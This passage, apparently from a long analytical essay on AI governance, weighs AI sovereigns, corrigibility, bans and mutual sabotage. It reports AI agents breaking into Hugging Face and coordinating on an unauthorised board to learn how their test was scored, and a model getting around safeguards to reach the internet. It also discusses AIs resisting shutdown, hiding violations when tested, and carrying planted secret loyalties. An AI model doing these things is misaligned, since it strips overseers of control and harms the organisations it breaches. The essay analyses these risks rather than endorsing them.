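For example, if 95% of extrapolated people wanted to end malaria and hardly anyone objected, the AI would end it. If 60% wanted everyone to follow one religion and the other 40% firmly objected, it would do nothing.

Yudkowsky also hoped his proposal would give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI. If an American and a Chinese project both planned an AI that would serve everyone equally, neither country would lose much by coming second. But each country would have to believe that the other would stick to that plan.

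#### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky started with all living people, including cruel ones. Animals, future generations and any digital minds would benefit only if the extrapolated people cared about them. He expected greater knowledge and maturity to weaken many cruel wishes, which is plausible for cruelty based on false beliefs but less so for people who simply enjoy it. The builders could also include only their own citizens or shareholders, and the same procedure would then produce a very different ruler.

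#### What happens when wishes do not converge

Two people who knew all the facts might still disagree about whether freedom matters more than equality. One person might also reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first, and "knowing more" does not determine that order.

Yudkowsky's AI would not intervene in such disagreements, but an AI in control cannot always stay neutral. Suppose half of humanity wants to divide the resources of space equally and the other half wants whoever arrives first to keep them. If the AI does nothing, the first to arrive will keep the resources, as the second half wants. The programmers would therefore have to make a political decision in advance about what happens when people disagree.

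#### Who judges the result

Yudkowsky considered letting a "Last Judge" preview the outcome and accept or veto it. But a good outcome might look wrong to anyone alive today. A slave owner in 1750, for example, would probably have vetoed a world without slavery. Without a judge, however, nobody could tell whether a strange result came from deeper wisdom or a programming error.

Yudkowsky soon regarded the 2004 document as out of date. In a later article for Arbital, an online encyclopedia, he wrote that the idea was too complicated for the first advanced AI anyone builds, though it might suit a project's second. Someone else would then have to hold control between the first AI and the second, and agree to give it up.

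### Misalignment, permanence and the people who write the goals

The case for an AI ruler assumes that the AI is well made. If an oracle, which only answers questions, has slightly wrong goals, a user may notice an odd answer before acting on it. A sovereign acts on its own goals without waiting for anyone to check. Almost any goal also gives an AI a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it achieve the goal. A badly made AI could therefore seek power even though its builders never gave it that goal.

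Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. But developers can hold back a model only while they still control it, so the builders of an AI ruler would have to find every serious fault before handing over power.

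The stability that would make an AI's promises credible would also make its mistakes last much longer than a human ruler's. Dictators die, and their successors often reverse at least some of their policies. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an AI could store many copies of its goals and compare them to correct errors in the copies, which might let an institution pursue the same values for millions of years.

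Even a perfectly stable and obedient AI needs designers, and the people who write its goals are in control until they switch it on. Outsiders could bribe or threaten them, or persuade an engineer to plant a hidden loyalty, even if the AI itself could not be bribed. An honest team would have to give up more power than anyone has ever had, although it could keep that power by making the AI obey the team.

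The team would also be deciding for everyone else. The newsletter Obsolete, which opposes the race to build AGI, grants that people may reasonably let machines make particular decisions when machines do it better. It distinguishes this from a small group of technologists making a permanent choice for all of humanity.

### Temporary and revocable mandates

One reply to the problem of permanence is to give the AI a limited term. In 2012 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed an "AI Nanny" only somewhat more intelligent than people. It would use worldwide surveillance and robots to prevent disasters while humanity worked out how to build superintelligence safely. It would have to give up control within 200 years, which is long enough for everyone who remembered governing themselves to have died. Even then, Goertzel wanted it to hand control to a more intelligent AI, not back to people.

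Another reply is to let people end the AI's rule whenever they choose. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues showed in *Corrigibility* (2015) that this is hard to build. An AI that values continuing its work at 10 and being switched off at 0 has a reason to disable the switch. If its builders raise the value of being switched off to 12, the AI has a reason to provoke them into switching it off. If they set both values at 10, the AI is indifferent and has no reason to keep the switch working.

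An AI that is unsure what people want may have a better reason to cooperate. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed that such an AI can gain by letting people switch it off, because it can learn about their wishes from their decision. This reason weakens as the AI grows more confident that it knows what people want, and an AI that had extrapolated everyone's volition might be very confident.

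Even a working switch would help only if people knew when to use it. After ten years of AI rule, they might depend on the AI for food, defence and most of what they know about its performance. Whoever controlled the switch would also hold much of the power. If six of nine governments could end the AI's rule, they could threaten to do so unless it favoured them, and the arrangement would have the same problems as control by a coalition.

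A mandate that expires unless people renew it is safer than one that continues until they revoke it, because if the council deadlocks, the AI's rule ends by default. The mandate could also be limited, perhaps to preventing rival superintelligences. But the AI's builders would still have to make it give up power on schedule, which is much harder than writing an expiry date into its instructions.

### Whether current AI keeps within its authority

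OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

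The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in July, when Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The misconfiguration was a human mistake, so these breaches are weaker evidence that the models ignored limits they had understood.

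In September an internal OpenAI model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Business Standard reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, which set it back against competitors. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By 19 November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. The release shows that OpenAI judged this model acceptable, but not that it had solved the problem.

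Anthropic also became more cautious in its public statements about the risk. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so safety work could keep up. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code that month, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). But Amodei said in November that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

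On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although Amodei said no security incident had prompted this.

These events show that leading developers cannot yet make their systems reliably respect limits, and may be slow to discover when a system has broken them. A developer that does not trust its AI to run a research programme unsupervised has no good basis for letting that AI govern anyone.

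These incidents are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test, and METR's explanation suggests an excessive interest in the score, not a wish to rule. The public also hears more about failures than about tasks that agents completed within their limits, so a few incidents cannot show how often agents exceed those limits. A more capable system might understand its limits better, but it might also hide violations better. If it could tell when it was being tested, good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of how it would behave in power. People could still stop the AI after each of these incidents, but they might not be able to stop an AI that ruled.

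### The November 2026 dispute over ceding decisions

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in an October lecture at Harvard that much of the AI industry accepts a future in which machines replace people as the main force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said they accept it because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good.

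OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives Ball's own views, explains how AI might come to rule. If AI ran a company better than people could, and human involvement only slowed it down, the company's managers and owners would have a strong incentive to step aside. If competition pushed every company to do the same, people could lose control of the economy without anyone deciding that AI should rule.

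On 25 November, Mills reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI. She relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who told her that some employees had reached a consensus that people will safely give such systems authority, and often should. "Some employees" could mean a handful or several hundred, and outsiders cannot check.

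Other parts of her report are on the record. Amodei said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what the systems think makes sense to reward in people. He has said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

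Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide, revealed in litigation, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete attributes the slide to Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and gives a fuller wording, where the phrase appears in brackets inside a question about the company's vision. The phrase could be a serious answer or a joke, so it is poor evidence of Anthropic's plans.

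Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post, in which he distinguishes governing society from automating particular tasks. He has mixed views about automation but calls handing over government "a terrible idea". He wrote that supporters of autocracy have long claimed it makes better decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, people should not trade self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

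This is a stronger objection than misalignment, because it would apply even to an AI that made no mistakes. But the line between governing and automating is less clear than Amodei suggests. Designing a cancer drug is plainly a task, whereas deciding how to distribute a society's resources is a large part of governing it. In his reply, Amodei defended an earlier remark about autonomous weapons but did not mention the one about AI distributing resources.

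Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote shortly before the Axios report that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He wanted a technology that gave everyone more agency, and thought the whole industry would have to leave its default path to achieve this. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian replied, according to Common Dreams, that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should force it to.

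Amodei similarly accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. All these companies compete for customers and political support, so each has a reason to present itself as the one that would keep people in charge.

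Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies know people do not want AI to take charge but have nothing better to offer. He considers every alternative he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all.

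## The view that no one should hold the role

Mowshowitz's exception, not building superintelligence at all, is one way to keep the controlling role empty. Another is to keep several AI projects competing under regulation so that none can dominate. Rival states could also keep the role empty if each were ready to sabotage any project that came close to dominance. Supporters of these approaches agree that a single holder would be too dangerous, but they disagree about how to prevent one.

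### Several competing projects

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines whether the United States and its allies should merge their AGI projects into one.

The main argument for merging Western AI projects is that the companies would stop racing each other. Hadshar and Davidson think merging would help less than it seems. Teams inside one project could still race, and regulation could slow several projects without merging them. Competitors also have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems, and to publish safety research so that they seem more responsible than their rivals.

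Pooling all the West's chips would probably speed up AI development, and a longer lead over China would leave more time to pause before superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to try to slow the Americans down. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause, however large its lead. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who expects a national project to use part of its lead for safety.

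The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to spend on defending them, but it would attract more serious attacks, possibly before its defences were ready. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. Hadshar and Davidson think merging is more likely to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which would try much harder to steal them.

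Their deciding concern is concentration of power. If there were only one Western project, no other would have the expertise to notice that an AI had a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. A project without competitors would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And because there is only one president, the government could involve itself more closely in one project than in five, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

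A merged project could have rules against all this. For example, it might have to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But it could abandon such a rule once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought conclude that the overall effect of centralising is very unclear, but "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. They list several ways they could be wrong. For example, good security might be possible only in a single project, or regulation might fail to restrain a race between companies. Later American policy supports the second worry, because Trump's order of June 2026 lets companies refuse to show the government their models before release.

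Their conclusion also depends on how likely they think misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. They put the chance below 10%, and say they have not modelled how to trade it off against the risk of dictatorship. Someone who put it at 50% could accept everything they say about power and still prefer one project, provided that merging slowed the race.

#### Limiting the leader's lead

Several projects can keep the role empty only if none of them gets far ahead. One of Forethought's suggestions for limiting a lead is to make the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. Effective computation counts improvements in algorithms as well as the amount of arithmetic.

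This rule would limit the gap in capability even if progress were very fast. If the leader's effective computation doubled every month, a rival six months behind would normally have a 64th as much, but under the rule it could buy a model trained with a tenth as much.

The rule has drawbacks, because each sale gives thieves another place to steal from, and rivals would still need enough chips to run what they bought. The government would also have to enforce it during an intelligence explosion, against the most capable company in the country. Hadshar and Davidson think measures like this could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely if governments implemented them well. Doing so would be difficult and would require roughly the same competence as running a single project well.

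### Rival states that can sabotage one another

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a balance between states called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. (Wang is the Meta executive who later objected to a "handover" of society to AI.) A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear that the rival would dominate it, or would lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, so it would have a reason to wreck the project first. If both sides know this, neither gains much by trying for dominance.

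A state might begin the sabotage by covertly corrupting a rival's training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. But under MAIM, states threaten to strike before a rival has finished building its AI, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people, should trigger sabotage. They want states to discuss such limits in advance, let each other verify what their data centres are doing, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that it looks like preparation for a bid for dominance.

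#### Whether the threat is believable

Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could carry out the threat. He says each would have to hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland, which neither can do without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects need huge data centres that are hard to hide underground, and that most companies have weak security. Their reply is good if a project runs at a few large sites, but weaker if the work can move to many smaller ones.

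Security also has to stay within a narrow range. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that it must be strong enough to keep the AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to see progress and interfere with it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. A company that protected its model weights well, as nearly everyone wants, would make that outcome more likely.

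Even a believable threat of sabotage may not deter a state from continuing its AI programme. Mazarr's RAND colleague Iskander Rehman and others have argued that a state that stops voluntarily loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged the programme, so it might as well carry on and hope to escape. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that early, limited sabotage would still slow the project, force it to spend money on defences, and show whether its government was willing to negotiate.

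#### Whether rivals could see enough

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could not observe each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model built with much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.

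If a government overlooked a rival's breakthrough, the rival might come to dominate it, and if it mistook an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence, it might start a needless war. A government that fears domination more than war has reason to strike before it is certain. Suppose it counts permanent domination as a loss of 100 and the conflict after a strike as a loss of 10, and is sure a strike would work. It should then strike whenever it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its rival is about to succeed. If it always struck at that threshold, and its estimates were accurate, nine out of ten strikes would be against false alarms.

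Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that their proposals reduce them by having states communicate and carry out inspections. They are right that states would be tempted to sabotage each other even without these proposals. They also think vague limits can deter, since nobody knows exactly how large a cyberattack would bring an American nuclear response, and no one has tried to find out. But this comparison doesn't settle Arnold's objection, because everyone notices when a power grid goes down, whereas the start of automated AI research might be visible only inside one company.

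Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while keeping pace with each other and making their societies harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever happens, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives anyone total dominance. If he is right, resilience looks better than MAIM, but the controlling role is also unlikely to arise. His plan offers less protection if one project suddenly gets far ahead.

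MAIM would also only prevent one state from gaining control over others. Even if the threat of sabotage kept both countries just short of superintelligence, a president or chief executive could still use the AI they had to take power at home. Smaller countries that could not sabotage anyone would have no say. Hendrycks and Khoja present the standoff as temporary, lasting some years until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

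### Forbidding superintelligence

A ban would stop anyone from building the AI that makes the role possible. On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and direct the US government to work with other countries to prevent it worldwide. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, and had not yet released the bill's full text.

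Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. He argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state gains from a technology nobody can control. He had also signed a call to prohibit it until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents, a weaker demand than Sanders's permanent ban.

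#### How a ban would work

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. Scher and colleagues calculate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

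The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit that MAGIC would set for everyone but itself. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone who owns more than 16 advanced chips would have to keep them in monitored buildings. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models, many of which took far more computation to train than the treaty would allow.

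Some research would also become illegal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years 16 chips could do what about 3,900 do today, and inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers. The treaty would therefore restrict work on more efficient training and better AI chips, and governments would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills for such work.

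Scher and colleagues want the ban to start before AI can automate much of AI research. After that, inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models, which is much more intrusive. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by September 2026, so these controls may soon be necessary. Scher and colleagues also admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

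#### How far the enforcer would resemble a holder

The treaty's enforcers would have most of a holder's power to stop rivals and part of its power over how the most capable AI is built and used. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, and a technical body under it that would track chips, inspect data centres, pause training runs and decide which research to forbid. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change the training limits for up to 30 days without the council's approval. As a last resort, member states could use cyberattacks or military force against a project to build superintelligence.

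But the enforcers would be much less dangerous than a project like MAGIC. They would have no superintelligence, their inspectors would depend on governments that kept their own armies, and the council could act only if both countries agreed. An official who tried to seize power through the technical body would command inspectors and records but would have no obedient AI workforce.

The need for both countries to agree also weakens the ban. Unless the final rules stopped an accused country from voting, either China or the United States could block a finding that it had cheated. Baruch and the Soviet Union were divided over the same veto problem. The United States and China could each still act alone on credible evidence, so the ban between them would ultimately rest on a threat of sabotage, much as MAIM does. Inspectors would at least give them better information than spies alone.

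Other countries would have little control over a council of two. *Article III* of another draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, would let a conference of all member states set policy and elect the council. That would be fairer, but the United States and China might refuse to let other countries choose who inspects them.

Governments could also misuse the powers to track chips and monitor researchers within their own countries. Scher and colleagues concede this but argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Their argument is strong if someone would otherwise build superintelligence soon, but weaker if it is still decades away, because people would then live under surveillance for years before it prevented anything.

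The ban might not keep the role empty forever. One suggested condition for lifting it is a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The council would then be well placed to decide who ran that project, so states that joined the treaty only to stop superintelligence might in effect be choosing who later holds the role.

### Whether refusing to choose leaves the choice to chance

The most serious objection to all these approaches is that someone may end up in the role whether or not anyone wants it filled. If one project can outrun the rest, then under competition control would go to whichever company happened to be ahead when the intelligence explosion began. Under MAIM it would go to the state that hid its work best, and under a ban it might go to a state that cheated. Nobody would have chosen any of these for its accountability or good judgement. On this view, it would be better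 to choose a holder early and build in checks while other actors can still insist on them.

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought agree that if centralisation is coming anyway, it is better to work on a good version early, but they don't think centralisation is inevitable. Expensive training runs push towards fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market has room for at least two. Governments can also protect national security through contracts and partnerships without merging the companies.

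Preparing one actor to hold the role could make it more likely that someone does. Merging AI projects would remove competitors that might have kept pace, and could prompt China to merge its own. It would also create a single organisation that ambitious people could try to capture. The checks on that organisation might then fail, and the world would have a dominant project that it could have avoided.

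The disagreement depends on how likely one project is to dominate if no holder is prepared. Suppose, using invented numbers, that preparing a holder raises the chance that one project dominates from 20% to 60%, but lowers the chance that such a project rules badly from 80% to 30%. The overall chance of bad rule is then 16% without preparation (0.2 × 0.8) and 18% with it (0.6 × 0.3), so preparing slightly raises the risk. But if one project had a 50% chance of dominating anyway, the risk without preparation would be 40%, and preparing would more than halve it. With these figures, preparation reduces the overall risk once the chance of dominance without it exceeds 22.5%.

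This leaves out war and misaligned AI, and nobody knows the real numbers. But it shows why people who agree about the dangers of concentrated power can disagree about centralising AI. They should want to choose a holder early if they expect a sudden, lasting lead, but not if they expect rivals to keep up.

Governments can also prepare without merging AI projects. Better ways to detect secret loyalties and protect model weights would help whether there is one project or several. A government could require any company to get approval before training a much more capable model. It would have to pass this law before it knew which company would lead, because a company already far ahead would have the motive and the means to resist.

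## Who could build the most capable AI and keep control of it

Choosing early who should control advanced AI makes most sense if one project is likely to get far ahead of the others. By September 2026, no project had visibly done so. Several American companies were nearly tied for the lead, and Chinese companies were some months behind. No government was known to have a comparable project, but governments controlled much of what the companies needed to continue operating.

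### How long leads have lasted

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks how long each model holds the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken the lead, for a median of about seven weeks.

Counting models rather than companies makes the lead look more fragile than it is. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in 2024 before the company's o1 overtook it and led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months in a row. Its o3-pro and GPT-5 together led for 119 days in 2025.

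But the margins have often been small. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, the 0.3-point gap is about a week of progress, and it is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

Other rankings also show a close race. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Elo ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, OpenAI 1,481 and the Chinese company DeepSeek 1,424. Under the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61%. But votes on everyday answers are weak evidence of how well a model can do AI research. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third on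 its own index in early September.

China seems to be four to six months behind. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 on Epoch's index in May 2026, slightly less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. Many open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, compared with three months in an October 2025 estimate.

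These comparisons mostly leave out unreleased models. A company might have a much better model in-house, and during an intelligence explosion it would have a strong reason not to release it. A lead of the same length would also matter far more then. If capability doubled every month, a seven-week lead would make the leader about three times as capable as its rival.

### What each candidate would need

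In mid-2025, Bostrom knew of no frontier project run by a government or an international body. Epoch's data suggest there were still none in June 2026, since companies built all the models near the top of its table. A secret government project would not appear in the table, though its data centres would be hard to hide.

The five candidates would therefore start from very different positions. The entries on security and time below rely on argument and historical parallels, because nobody has measured either.

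| Candidate | Computing power and money | Staff | Security of the weights | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Already has both, but depends on investors | Already employed | Probably too weak against a determined state | None |
| National project | Could use companies' chips and public money | Needs the companies' researchers to stay | Help from intelligence agencies, but a more attractive target | Short if it takes over a company, otherwise years |
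| Coalition of democracies | Potentially the most, if the United States joins | A contractor's staff and allied researchers | More countries and sites to protect | Probably years |
| Global consortium | Potentially very large, but nobody has promised any | Would have to recruit and vet them | Hardest, with staff from rival states | Probably years |
| AI ruler | Whatever its builders give it | Could do most of the work itself | Earlier copies could become rivals | Must wait for someone else to build it |

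A newcomer would need much more computing power than a single training run uses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. A consortium that budgeted only for the final run might have a tenth of the computing power it needed.

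Delay would make this worse. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold each year, so it would grow about elevenfold in the two years a new body might take to set up. If the leading company kept pace and the new body then bought as much capacity as that company has today, the new body would have about an eleventh as much as the company. A coalition or consortium could avoid most of this delay by taking over an existing company's machines, but only if the company's home government agreed.

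An international project is also a long way from starting. The UN's 2024 report on governing AI proposed a scientific panel, training programmes and ways to coordinate. Bostrom considers these proposals modest first steps.

Money is less of an obstacle for states than for most companies, though few governments could match the largest cloud companies' infrastructure spending without new taxes or borrowing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI developers rely mainly on outside investment, even though their revenue has roughly tripled each year. If investors lost confidence, a company might have to stop before it reached AGI, whereas a determined government could continue.

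A government can take over an AI company's buildings more easily than its workforce. Staff numbers at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, so much of these companies' knowledge is held by people who joined recently and could leave. A government that seized a company against its employees' wishes might get the chips and model weights but lose many of the researchers who knew how to improve them.

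A newcomer could catch up faster by starting with an open-weight model that was only a few months behind the frontier. But the highest-scoring open models in Epoch's June table were Chinese. A coalition of democracies that used one would first have to rule out a secret loyalty, which is very hard to do with a model someone else trained.

Little public evidence shows which candidate would protect its weights best. Forethought points out that some security weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, so a merged project could be easier to steal from if it became much larger than the projects it replaced. A successful theft could erase a six-month lead in a day if the thief had enough chips to use the weights.

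### Research that speeds itself up

A six-month lead is unlikely to be decisive unless AI progress becomes much faster. Much of the evidence that such a speedup is happening comes from the AI companies themselves.

Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading is level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 and means the AI can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people. None was at level 5, where AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without human involvement.

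Anthropic based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate work done by AI is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The index also measures who does the work, not how fast research is going. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI could do 80% of a project instantly, but people took as long as before on the other 20%, the project would go only five times as fast.

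#### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham and colleagues estimate when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if a company added no more people or chips. This happens if the product of three quantities is greater than one:

- The first is how much algorithms improve in response to more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have been tripling each year, which gives a value of 1.
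- The second is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. They put this at about 6.5, which means that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven ECI points.
- The third is how much each extra ECI point adds to research effort. This is the hardest to measure.

The third quantity therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

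To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, below the 15% required. At 15% per point, staff would have been about nine times as productive.

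Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. The workers estimated these gains themselves, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also cite an estimate of ten times. If the higher figure is right and nothing else changes, each point needs to add only about 7%, so the 9% estimate would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, though nobody outside the company knows how large that share is.

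The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration so far, but weak evidence about the next few years. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point of capability to help research more than earlier points did. In a 2025 METR study they cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computation would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, gave 8%.

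#### Why an acceleration might stop

An acceleration could also end quickly. If software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. AI might make rapid progress on work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, while new model designs remain slow to test.

Computing power could be another limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic advances bring large benefits only in very large training runs. A company that discovered such advances but could not get more chips might gain little from them.

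Even a long acceleration would not necessarily leave one company in front, because its closest rivals would probably be speeding up too. The leader would be more likely to break away if it kept its best model for its own research and left everyone else with weaker ones. It would then lose sales, which companies use to pay for chips and attract investors. A company that already had enough money and chips could afford that loss, and a government project might not need sales at all.

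### Chips, electricity and force

Companies have the researchers, the code and the working models, so for now only they can build the most capable AI. But they depend on chips from a few countries, electricity from public grids and permission to build. Local opposition alone stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A national government can do much more, such as ban exports, cut off power or send in the police.

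How long this leverage lasts depends on what drives progress. If faster progress needs more chips, a government can restrain a company by stopping deliveries. A company that received no new chips for a year would lose about 70% of its share of the world's computing power at current growth rates. If better software is enough, the company could keep progressing with the machines it has, and the government would have to shut them down to stop it. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that chips still matter a great deal, which favours states for now.

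A coalition that included the United States, Taiwan and the countries that make chipmaking equipment could deny advanced chips to almost any rival. No company could do this, and the United States could not do it without its allies' help. This is the best argument that a coalition could keep control of advanced AI once it had gained it. The nine founding members MacAskill proposes would still need Taiwan, which he leaves out at first.

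However, controlling the supply of chips would not give the coalition the ability to build AGI. It would still need a contractor to build it, and all its members would have to enforce the restrictions even when selling chips was profitable. Restrictions may also only slow down a capable rival, since DeepSeek has built a strong model with much less infrastructure than its competitors use.

An American company is therefore most likely to build AGI first, but the US government is better able to keep control of it, if it acts while it is still stronger than the company. A coalition could hold back rivals more effectively than either, but it probably could not form in time unless governments started before AGI looked close. A global consortium would take even longer to set up, though it would have fewer rivals to hold back if China joined. An AI ruler would need one of these actors to build it,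 but might then be the hardest to displace.

### Signs that one project is breaking away

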